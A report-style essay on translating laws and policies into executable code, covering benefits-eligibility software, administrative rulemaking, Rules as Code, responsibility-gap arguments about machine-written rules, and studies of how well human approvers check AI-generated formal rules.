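Suppose an applicant spends 60 days with her sister and then 60 days with a friend. The definition alone doesn't settle whether the count restarts when she moves, so the translator has to decide. That decision is an interpretation, like the bank's choice between attempted and completed transfers. Someone with authority over the instruction should make it, or at least know about it and agree, because a translator who chooses alone sets policy for every applicant in the same position.

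In Citron's third hypothetical, the code excludes anyone staying with relatives from counting as homeless. This adds a condition that the definition doesn't contain. Colorado's "approved facility" requirement for pregnant women was a real example. Only a body with the power to make the rule can add a condition to it, and if the condition conflicts with a statute, only the legislature can. Leaving out an exception has the same effect, because people lose something they had under the text.

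In the hard cases, it is unclear whether the translator has interpreted the rule or added to it. A regulation might require "adequate" housing or "prompt" notice, but software usually needs a number. A translator who turns "prompt" into five days can call that an interpretation, although the word doesn't imply five days rather than four or seven.

### When a requirement needs public notice

US administrative law has to make a similar distinction. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, defines a rule to include almost any general statement of policy meant to apply in future. For many rules, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, and issue a final version that responds to them and explains its reasons, a process known as notice and comment. States have similar laws that cover much of how they run benefits programmes.

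The act exempts interpretative rules, which explain what existing law requires, along with statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedures. Roughly, an agency must invite public comment before it creates an obligation, but it can clarify an existing one without consulting anyone.

In Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture (1996), a federal appeals court distinguished interpreting a rule from making one. The department required dealers to keep animals in suitably strong enclosures, and it interpreted this to mean that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high. The court struck down the fence requirement. Eight feet might have been a sensible height, but the department couldn't derive it from the regulation, so it was an arbitrary choice that required notice and comment. By that reasoning, many of the numbers that translators supply to make a vague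 standard computable would also require notice and comment, at least if the translator works for a government agency.

Automation also weakens the reason for exempting interpretations. An interpretative rule is supposed to lack the force of law, so officials can depart from it when a case calls for that. Once the rule is in code, they may be unable to. Citron therefore suggests that agencies consider not automating interpretations and policy statements. This would avoid the problem, but agencies rely heavily on informal guidance, and few benefits systems could run without it.

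It is less clear whether an agency can make a rule by accident. Citron argues that courts look at what an agency does, and cites a case in which the Federal Communications Commission followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement about 292 times out of 300. The court held that the commission had adopted a rule. The comparison with Colorado is imperfect, because the commission had written its policy down and meant to apply it, whereas Colorado didn't know it had an "approved facility" requirement.

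Citron's argument also has less legal support than it once did. Some courts used to require notice and comment when an agency substantially changed its interpretation of a regulation, and she cited the leading decision. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015, in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association. A federal agency that recodes a real interpretation therefore doesn't need to consult the public, though state law may be stricter.

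A more recent proposal avoids the question of intent. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that government software can be a rule in its own right if it meets three conditions. Officials must be required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. Its design must rule out, across cases, lines of reasoning that the law permits. The design must also shape the official record that courts later review.

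Talbert's main example is a program the Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use. It takes them through a five-step evaluation and generates the explanation a court will read if the claimant appeals. If the program leaves no room for a permitted argument, the argument never appears in the record and the judge has no reason to ask about it. Without amending the regulation, the agency once updated the program to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using a particular rule to direct a decision. The update is a weaker example than it looks, because if the regulation already ruled out that use, the agency was only enforcing the law.

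The immigration example is stronger, as Talbert acknowledges. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses software to recommend whether to detain people, and at one point the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. The change would be easy to recognise as policy if the agency had announced it in a memo.

Talbert is a data scientist, not a lawyer, and names no court that has applied these conditions to software. Under the third condition, Colorado's system might escape the test because it kept so little record of its reasoning, even though better records would have made it easier to challenge.

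None of this law applies to the bank, because private companies can change their policies without public comment. But the bank has the same division of authority internally. Its compliance team can leave copying to a translator but should make the interpretations itself, and the translator should not add conditions that the team didn't write.

### Writing the law and the code together

Citron treats translation as a danger to contain. A movement called Rules as Code holds that governments should do it earlier and in public. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term for an official version of laws and regulations that computers can read and apply consistently. Usually, officials finish the text, and each state or contractor then codes it separately. Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* (2022), a guide from Georgetown University, says this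 leaves much of the interpretation to whoever builds the technology.

Supporters want policy officials, lawyers and programmers to draft the text and the code together, as teams in New Zealand tried in 2018. A programmer could then ask whether the 90 days restart while the people drafting the definition can still amend it. Digital Government Hub describes a future in which people can review a regulation, its logic in plain language and its code side by side, knowing that all three are official. Everyone who runs the programme would start from the same code, and officials would be responsible for the choices in it.

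Some evidence suggests that coding a text exposes its faults. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using a language model to help turn US tax provisions into Prolog, a logic programming language. Running the Prolog rules revealed inconsistencies more reliably than prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same rules. But this method finds contradictions, and a word with two reasonable meanings, such as "transferred", produces none once the translator has picked one meaning. The ambiguity surfaces only if someone raises it during drafting.

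Joint drafting also gives programmers more influence over policy. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. She worries that agencies will come to prefer simple rules even when there are good reasons for more flexible ones. When programmers join the drafting, the code may match the law better partly because the law has become easier to code.

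The sharpest disagreement is over whether the code should have legal force. Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argued in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021) that it should not, because code is one interpretation of the law and courts must remain free to reject it. In Colorado, the written law prevailed over the software, so the income limit for cancer patients was a mistake that the state had to correct. If the decision tables had been law, the limit would have been valid until someone repealed it.

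Supporters could reply, probably correctly, that official code would have gone through more checks than Colorado's did. But a government could get most of the benefit of drafting together without giving code legal force. It could publish the code as its own interpretation and provide that the text prevails where they differ. Code can also be useful without deciding any claims. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) formalises California's food assistance rules to check the explanations that automated systems give for their decisions.

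### A system that "taught itself" the rules

Under Citron's argument, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. If the code adds a condition that the statute doesn't contain, that condition harms the same claimants and needs the same authority either way. But some models produce decisions without translating any written rule.

During the pandemic, Wisconsin had a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions. The head of the state's unemployment division later said that "AI taught itself all of the eligibility rules in the state of Wisconsin" from four million claims that people had already decided, and that it made no mistakes.

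The tool dealt only with holds, which are flags on claims whose eligibility the state can't immediately verify. The model scored each hold on how likely it was that the state should approve the claim. The tool then either lifted the hold, which released the benefits, or left it for a member of staff. Officials stressed that the tool never denied anyone benefits. It lifted 169,257 holds in about six months, and the backlog was gone within a month.

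State auditors were less satisfied. They projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%, and found that the agency had tested the model before launch but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. Ho and colleagues caution that these rates are hard to interpret. A federal measure of human decisions shows errors in 29% to 33% of cases, but it also counts procedural faults such as an inadequate explanation. The tool may have been no worse than the staff, but nobody collected the evidence needed to tell.

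It is doubtful that the model learned the rules, even if its decisions were good. It learned which claims staff had tended to approve, and that can differ from the law. If caseworkers had routinely applied a condition that no statute contained, the model would have learned that too. The model contains no written rule for an official to compare with the statute, so the tests of coverage and faithfulness cannot be applied. When the legislature changes the law, the old decisions also become a poor guide, and the agency said it would need to retrain the model after a significant change.

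Ho and colleagues propose that agencies measure the error rates of such systems before adopting them and keep measuring afterwards. They argue that due process already requires this, because a court can't weigh the risk of a wrongful denial if nobody knows how large it is. Measurement suits a system like Wisconsin's better than public comment does, since there is no text to comment on. But to count errors, evaluators must first decide which answers are correct, which in ambiguous cases means choosing an interpretation.

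### Models that code benefit rules

Other projects do start from the written policy. For the Digital Government Hub report, the Georgetown teams tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on food stamp and Medicaid policies from seven states. They did most of the testing in 2024, and all of these models are now several generations old.

In one experiment, the models scored 40% for completeness when asked for all of a programme's eligibility criteria at once, compared with 62% when asked about one criterion at a time. Yet the incomplete answers scored 90% for relevance, so a reader who didn't know the policy might not notice that anything was missing. A model that left out the same criteria when writing code would produce the kind of coverage failure described earlier. The two people who scored the answers weren't experts in the states' policies, so the exact percentages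 may be unreliable.

In another experiment, the teams had a model write eligibility code and judged whether it was accurate, logically consistent and complete. They found that models could help turn policy into code, but that complex logic still required outside knowledge and repeated human review. Models did better with detailed prompts and simple rules, which is a problem for benefits, where a three-month limit can have six exceptions.

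Research on tax law suggests that stronger models do much better. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could turn tax statutes and the facts of a case into a logic program that calculated the answer. Without worked examples, smaller models solved at most a handful of cases. Every larger model solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

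As the models improve, the standard researchers use to grade the models' code matters more. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier work on coded law and finds that researchers graded it against an agency's own code, a calculator, other coded versions or a single official outcome. None used independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law. An agency's own code is the most convenient of these standards and also the riskiest. Researchers who graded a model against Colorado's decision tables in 2005 would have marked it wrong for leaving out the tables' income limit on cancer patients.

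## Does the use of a model leave nobody responsible?

Colorado could in principle have found the employee who put the "approved facility" condition into its decision tables and asked why. If a model had written the tables, there would have been no such employee. Some philosophers think that harm done in this way can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

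### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine, which assigns it to whoever had control. The manufacturer tells the operator how the machine will behave, and an operator who then uses it accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer didn't program that decision and couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The general argument is roughly this:

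1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee the result.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine lack that control and foresight over some of what it does.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias doesn't usually separate moral from legal responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that the argument is about blame, which narrows its conclusion a good deal. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, many ethicists find the gap hard to accept because it seems to leave victims with no moral right to compensation. But in the case of the bounced rent payment, the bank can owe compensation even if nobody is to blame.

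### From a machine's action to a machine's rule

The lift acts, whereas a translation model only writes something that a policy engine later applies. Adapted to translation, the argument becomes:

1. A person is to blame for the harm a rule does only if they had control over what the rule required and could foresee its effects.
2. When a model writes the rule, nobody controls or foresees how the model reads the instruction.
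3. The model can't be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame when a misread rule does harm.

This version has a gap because its first premise is about control over the rule and its second is about control over the model's interpretation. Someone who can't predict how a model will interpret a sentence can still control which rules go into force by reading the model's output before approving it. Similarly, a magazine editor decides what to print without knowing in advance what contributors will send.

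Matthias's own account of the technology supports this objection. Older AI systems stored their knowledge as explicit facts and rules, which people could inspect at any time and correct. Matthias sees no great problem of responsibility with these systems. The problem arises with neural networks, because their knowledge is spread across many numbers that nobody can read directly, and it gets worse if the network keeps learning while in use. A translation model is a neural network, but the Dogwood rule it writes is explicit text that doesn't change once the bank has put it into force.

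The closest case in Matthias's paper is genetic programming, in which a process modelled on evolution produces a program. Matthias says this adds a layer of machine-written code between programmers and their product, and that they can't check this code for errors. That may be true of a long program that evolved by trial and error, but it isn't true of a transfer cap that fits on a few lines.

### When reading the rule is not enough

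The approver can work through a few transfers on paper before the transfer cap affects any customer, see that the rule refuses the $5,000 transfer, and send it back. This gives the approver about as much control as a manager ever had over an engineer's code, but only if someone has the time, skill and opportunity to read the rule.

An approver can quickly run out of time to check rules. Suppose an insurer has a model translate 2,000 sentences from its claims manual. At the error rate in Habib and colleagues' experiment, 31 in 714, about 87 of the rules would misstate their sentences. An approver who spent five minutes on each rule would need more than four working weeks. If the insurer used the experiment's automatic comparison to select rules for review, people would have to read only about 200, but around 14 wrong rules would get through.

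Matthias counts supervision as impossible when nobody could do it even in principle, but also when it would cost too much, which is a very different excuse. The insurer could hire more reviewers, translate fewer rules or start with the ones that could do the most damage, so its lack of control is partly its own choice.

Skill is a problem if the compliance officer who owns the rule can't read the formal language and so doesn't know what the rule requires. Matthias describes a similar difficulty with machines that have more information than their operators, such as radar-based flight controls. The bank's difficulty is easier to fix. A fixed template can turn the rule back into English, or a colleague who reads Dogwood can show the compliance officer how the rule applies to a dozen sample cases. If the bank arranges neither, the approver has a good excuse, but the manager who assigned the task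 may not.

If a model reads the written policy when a request arrives, writes a rule for that request and has the engine apply it immediately, nobody has an opportunity to see the rule before it takes effect, and perhaps nobody sees it afterwards. Matthias's argument applies to such a system almost as he wrote it. Adding a reviewer would defeat the system's purpose. Matthias says much the same about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, since nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result.

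Even so, someone decided to build the system without a review. Drunk drivers have little control at the moment they crash, but people blame them because they had control when they chose to drink and drive. Many philosophers accept this way of tracing blame to an earlier choice. Without it, a company that never read its rules would have a better excuse under the control condition than one that read them and missed a mistake.

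Tracing works only if the danger was foreseeable at the time of the earlier choice. The insurer can't predict which sentences the model will misread, but it can easily predict that there will be some. Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge doesn't help assign responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. That conclusion seems too hasty. A restaurant that knows one in twenty of its oysters is bad can't predict which guest will fall ill, but it is still to blame for serving them. However, an error rate doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. One wrong rule in 23 might be reckless for drug doses and tolerable for refunds, especially if the engineers did worse.

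### Could the model be responsible?

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) challenges the assumption that an AI system can't be responsible for what it does. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) summarises a related proposal by the philosopher Christian List. List suggests treating some AI systems like companies and other group agents, which can bear a form of moral and legal responsibility.

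Holding the model responsible would do little for the bank's customer. Unlike a company, a translation model has no money to pay compensation and no directors to replace. Blaming the model also would not excuse the people around it, because several parties can share the blame for one harm.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a different explanation for why nobody answers for so many computer failures. She argued that someone is often to blame, but four barriers make it hard to see who. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the list of barriers for machine learning.

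One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a system that the most visible cause of a harm is often far from the decision behind it. At the bank, the policy engine visibly blocked the rent money, but the decision came earlier in the pipeline. Machine learning adds more people, because a company may build its service on a model that another company trained.

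Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. Harms from translation should be easier to trace than most, because each stage of the pipeline produces a readable text for the next. If someone keeps every version, an investigator can find the stage where the meaning changed.

The next barrier to accountability is that people tend to treat software "bugs" as a natural hazard, like bad weather. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable because nobody expects a model to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its makers can attribute each missed tumour to the expected 6% error rate. If nobody accepts that excuse for a particular patient, the makers can call the miss a bug, and if that fails too, they can go back to the error rate.

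A model provider could defend a mistranslated rule in the same way, but less convincingly. A missed tumour is a single error, whereas a wrong rule stays in force and affects one customer after another, so the provider and the bank have many chances to notice it. Better tools also make more errors avoidable, and once an easy comparison catches most mistranslations, skipping it starts to look negligent.

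A third barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. "The AI misread our policy" sounds like an explanation, so people tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can also scapegoat the human user, and cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system. In a specification pipeline, the likely scapegoat is the approver, who may take the blame merely for signing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone."

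The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies vigorously defend their property rights but disclaim responsibility for what their products do. A model provider could cite trade secrecy to stop outsiders from examining its translator, while leaving customers to judge whether each rule is correct. The bank would then have to answer for a translator it can't inspect. Liability law determines whether a contract can divide responsibility this way.

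If Nissenbaum is right, an investigator with good records and clear duties to refer to will therefore usually find who was at fault, whereas Matthias's argument implies that the investigator may find only that everyone had a good excuse. Nissenbaum's diagnosis looks more accurate for most translated rules, because someone could have read the rule at some point.

### Blaming the person who delegated

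Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Himmelreich (2019) gives a much fuller account of responsibility for deploying a machine, using autonomous weapons as the example. The commander chooses whether to deploy the weapon but doesn't choose its targets. Roughly, Himmelreich says the commander has control over a harm if, in all relevantly similar situations, the harm would follow from the order to deploy and wouldn't happen without that order. By analogy, the manager who turned on the bank's translation service had control over the harm from its rules.

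The analogy is imperfect, because a model can translate the same text differently each time. Only some of Palumbo and colleagues' translations blocked the legitimate cancellation, so the decision to translate didn't reliably lead to the harm. Himmelreich presents the test as sufficient but not necessary for control, so a manager who fails it might still have had control in some other sense.

A manager can also say that the particular error was unforeseeable, and Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside the question of foresight. Perhaps the bigger difficulty is that delegating may have been the right decision. If the model misreads fewer rules than the engineers did, and the bank checks the model's output sensibly, it is hard to say what the manager did wrong.

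### Blaming the organisation

Sometimes each person in an organisation knows too little to deserve much blame, but the organisation as a whole knows enough. At the bank, the person who bought the service might know that it misreads some rules, while the compliance officer knows what each rule should mean. If nobody combines what the two of them know, the bank is at fault for organising its work badly.

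Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies could leave nobody to blame long before machines could learn, because a decision that passes through many people can leave each of them with an excuse. Blaming the bank solves this formally, but it will change how carefully people read the rules only if the bank assigns someone to read them and allows enough time to do it.

### Answering without blame

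A more modest reply accepts that nobody may be to blame but holds that someone must still be answerable. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that responsibility should aim less to assign blame for the past than to help people act better in future. On this view, the designers and users of an AI system should answer to the people it affects, because designers and users can understand moral reasons and the machine can't.

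For a mistranslated rule, that could mean telling the customer what went wrong, correcting the rule and looking for others like it. The survey by Cranefield and Oren lists a guarantee that the failure won't happen again as a possible remedy, along with redress, compensation and sanctions. None of this requires anyone to have foreseen the error.

If a model wrote a rule at run time and nobody saved it, the company can apologise but can't explain the rule. Companies may also come to treat explanations as routine if they never face anything worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims may become less likely to receive compensation.

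### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher presents Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If the harm traces to a person who deserves blame, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't an appropriate target for blame either, then nobody deserves blame and the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

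The second half of the dilemma is to accept Matthias's conclusion but deny that it is a problem. That is often reasonable. People accept that a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, provided its builders took proper precautions, and the philosophers Simpson and Müller have argued that AI should be treated the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what proper precautions are for AI. This objection applies to translation. Engineers have standards for how much load a bridge should carry, but it is much less clear how many rules an approver can reasonably sign in an hour.

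Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option does some moral harm, but few refund policies involve such choices.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's view "fatalism" and the attempts to dismiss the problem "deflationism". They divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. One is a gap in blame. Another is a gap in everyday explanation, as when a compliance officer can't tell a colleague why a rule works as it does. A third arises when a government agency can't give the public the account it owes of its decisions, as with Colorado's benefits system.

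The fourth gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people do not realise that preventing a harm is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it. This could easily happen at the bank if the compliance team assumed that Amazon's automatic checks cover the meaning of a rule, while Amazon left its meaning to the compliance team. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system, including its people and procedures, so that it follows the relevant human reasons and the people in charge are capable of their part. Their proposal is only a sketch, but it rightly focuses on how an organisation arranges the work, which causes most of the failures in a specification pipeline.

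### The same wrong rule from three authors

The airline's faulty cancellation rule is a useful test because nobody could defend it as a reasonable reading of the policy. The policy required a reason only from customers relying on travel insurance, but the rule required one from everybody. Suppose a passenger who qualified without insurance loses an $800 fare because of the rule.

There are at least three ways the rule could have come about. An engineer might have written it and put the condition in the wrong place. A model might have written it, and an approver signed it after comparing it with the policy. Or a model might have written it while the passenger waited, and the engine applied it before anyone saw it. The philosophers were writing about lifts, weapons and cars, so the verdicts below extend their positions to a new case.

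| Position | Engineer wrote it | Model wrote it, approver signed it | Model wrote it at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The engineer is to blame | The approver is to blame if able to check the rule; otherwise perhaps nobody | Nobody is to blame |
| Himmelreich | The engineer had control, and so did whoever put the rule into force | Whoever put the rule into force had control | Whoever chose to deploy the system had control |
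| Blame the organisation | The airline, perhaps with the engineer | The airline, perhaps with the approver | The airline |
| Answer without blame | The airline must explain and repair | The airline must explain and repair | The airline must explain and repair, if it kept a record |
| Tigard | The engineer is to blame, so there is no gap | Either someone is to blame or nobody deserves it; no gap | Either someone is to blame or nobody deserves it; no gap |
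| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | A gap is possible if the work passed through many hands | A gap is likely if the approver lacked time or skill | Gaps in both blame and explanation are likely, but better design could narrow them |

Matthias holds that errors in a traditional program are always the programmer's, and that the programmer can rightly take responsibility for them, but this is too simple. Most of the small teams in the bankruptcy experiment misread the statute without realising it. An engineer who took ordinary care, worked from a confusing policy and had nobody to ask might have a decent excuse too. If so, replacing the engineer with a model doesn't create the responsibility gap, though it may make such gaps more common.

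When an approver signs a rule written by a model, part of the difficulty is deciding whose decision it was. *Owning Decisions* (2024) distinguishes holding someone accountable, which requires knowledge and control, from attributing an action to them as an expression of who they are. An approver might have enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, even though the model was the first to misread the policy. That may be why it seems harsh to blame the approver as heavily as the engineer. But signing the rule was still the approver's own act, and anyone who could read the rule could have found the fault by comparing it carefully with the policy.

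The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when the model writes the rule at run time, but it depends on what the airline did beforehand. An airline that never measured the error rate and gave passengers no way to reach a person is to blame for running the system that way. If it tested the system thoroughly, saved every rule and let staff overturn refusals, there may be nobody to blame for the passenger's loss, but the airline should still refund the $800. A rule written at run time may harm fewer people than the engineer's, because the next passenger gets a new one. For the same reason, the airline might see only a single odd refusal and never discover the error.

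## What a human approval of a generated rule is worth

An approver is the last person who can stop a wrong rule before it harms anyone, and the easiest to blame if they don't. AWS leaves customers to judge whether each generated Dogwood rule means what its author intended.

Another Amazon product, which checks AI answers against a formal version of a customer's source document, works similarly. Customers complained about having to repair the formal version by hand. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, software now diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes in formal logic, and the customer approves each change before it takes effect.

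It makes sense to leave the judgment with the customer because, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. If the bank meant completed transfers, Amazon can't find that out without asking.

But the approver also has to know what the rule does. AWS offers its authoring service to customers "whatever your technical background", so a compliance officer who can't read Dogwood may have to judge rules written in it. A single word can change what a rule does. In the transfer cap, "request" makes refused transfers count toward the total, while "response" would count only completed ones. InfoQ notes that the two versions of its smaller cap also differ by one word.

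It is fair to hold the approver to this judgment only if they can understand the rule, have the time and evidence to check it, and are free to refuse it. An approver who has to justify every refusal to a manager waiting for a launch has little freedom to refuse.

Approval is also supposed to put the bank's authority behind the translator's interpretation. Signing the transfer cap does that only if the approver noticed that refused transfers count toward it. Otherwise the bank is enforcing a choice that nobody with authority made.

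### Checking rules for a robot

Few researchers have tested whether people can check formal rules. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from the previous decade that called such rules easy for humans to interpret, but none of those papers had tested the rules on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a rule that limited what the blue team's robots could do. The rule was written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that depend on time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game, which meant avoiding the red robots and bringing a flag home. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that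 a plan could obey it and still lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without looking would have scored about 50%. (The comparison is slightly harsh, because participants got no credit for rejecting a bad rule for the wrong reason, and an approver only needs to reject it.)

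Participants usually approved the rules, whether they were valid or allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. An approver at the bank would make the same mistake by approving the cap after trying one ordinary transfer and seeing it go through.

The rules appeared as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. Participants preferred the English, but it didn't measurably improve their accuracy. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, though the 13 most familiar with them were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

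Other studies suggest that training isn't enough. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that researchers with experience of a related logic made errors similar to students'. They started the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's checking with active learning, a standard teaching method, but the task remained difficult.

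### Checking generated code

The robot experiment used an unfamiliar game and a difficult notation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, in a language they already knew. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with its documentation and an assertion, a line of code specifying what must be true of the function's output. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and about half were wrong.

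The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Their average confidence was about four out of five whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with Python, or with writing assertions, made people more accurate.

Some faults were much harder to see than others. One function returns the elements that two lists share, listing each once. The incorrect assertion for it is wrong when a shared element appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion caught the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. By contrast, 75% caught an assertion that left out a requirement for whole numbers.

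Ten more programmers thought aloud while they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. They often matched each part of the assertion with a part of the documentation, which works well for finding a missing part. This method would probably miss the error in the airline's cancellation rule, which contained every condition in the policy but had one in the wrong place.

Most questions also included an English comment explaining the assertion. The comments made no overall difference, even when they were exact, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that they would help. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did. They also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

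### An illustration with 200 rules

As an illustration, suppose a model translates a document into 200 rules, 20 of which are wrong, and an approver judges the rules as accurately as these programmers did.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 180 correct rules | 133 | 47 |
| 20 wrong rules | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 143 | 57 |

The approver rejects about half of the wrong rules but also about a quarter of the correct ones, so approval lowers the error rate among rules in force only from 10% to about 7%. Approval at this level of accuracy multiplies the odds that a rule is wrong by 0.51/0.74, or about 0.69, whatever the starting error rate.

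The rejections cause a problem too, since 47 of the 57 rejected rules were fine. Colleagues who have to rework them will soon notice that most rejections are mistaken, and the approver may respond by rejecting fewer rules.

A second, equally accurate approver would cut the error rate to about 5% if the two approvers' mistakes were independent, but people tend to miss the same faults. Nine in ten programmers missed the fault involving repeated elements, so a second approver would add little protection against it.

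The programmers spent a little over two minutes on each question, so 200 rules would take more than seven hours. In a small pilot, Kaufman and colleagues found that people began to lose attention after ten.

The true rates for policies could be better or worse. A compliance officer knows the bank's policy far better than the programmers knew the functions, and has more at stake than a $12 gift card. Access rules may also be simpler than assertions about lists. But about half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and an approver who sees only one bad rule in ten may look less carefully. The researchers also used only functions for which the models had produced both a correct and a plausible but incorrect assertion, so the faults may not be typical. And the calculation assumes each rule is either right or wrong, which isn't true of the transfer cap. Siu and colleagues likewise decline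 to apply their figures to real robots.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

The tendency to trust a computer's answer, which Citron feared in benefits offices, is called automation bias. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one reason that asking people to approve complex formal statements leads to meaningless confirmation. The paper compares it with the way people dismiss security and medical alerts.

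Both experiments fit this account, but neither establishes it. Siu and colleagues say their participants leaned towards approval because people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort. They do not mention trust in machines as a cause. Kaufman and colleagues think their participants may have trusted AI too readily, but also that showing that a statement is wrong may be harder than confirming that it is right. Neither team compared machine-written rules with rules that participants believed a person had written.

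How an organisation can improve approvals depends on why approvers miss faults. If they trust the model too much, it might help to tell them that one rule in ten is wrong, or to plant a few known errors and see whether they find them. If the faults are hard to see, a warning will mostly make approvers reject more good rules.

### The approver as a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

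An approver doesn't fit this description as easily as someone supervising a self-driving car, who may have only seconds to react. Approvers can spend an afternoon on a rule, consult a colleague and refuse to sign. An approver who has all these options and signs without reading the rule deserves the blame.

The compliance officer who can't read Dogwood does fit. The officer's signature makes it look as though someone checked what the rule means, when nobody did. If customers complain, the bank can point to the officer, and Amazon can point to its advice to review every rule. The manager who chose the officer for the task may go unnoticed.

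An approver who can read the language is harder to judge, because they could have seen the fault. Kaufman's programmers could read Python and had no deadline for each question, yet they still missed half the faults. If most competent people would have missed a fault, one approver's failure to see it is poor evidence of carelessness. The bank could check this by giving the same rule to several other qualified people before it disciplines anyone. If they miss the fault too, the bank should change how it reviews rules.

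### Asking about cases instead of code

Approvers may do better if they judge examples instead of code. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the one correct program among five AI suggestions. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each.

Participants gave the right answer 40% of the time with the ordinary version, which only displayed the five programs. Another version first showed two test cases, each with a proposed result, and asked whether the correct program should pass them. It then removed the programs that disagreed with the participant's answers. Accuracy rose to 84%, and participants reported less mental effort. Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to choose from, but removing one or two wrong ones would raise the chance of guessing correctly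 only from one in five to one in three at best.

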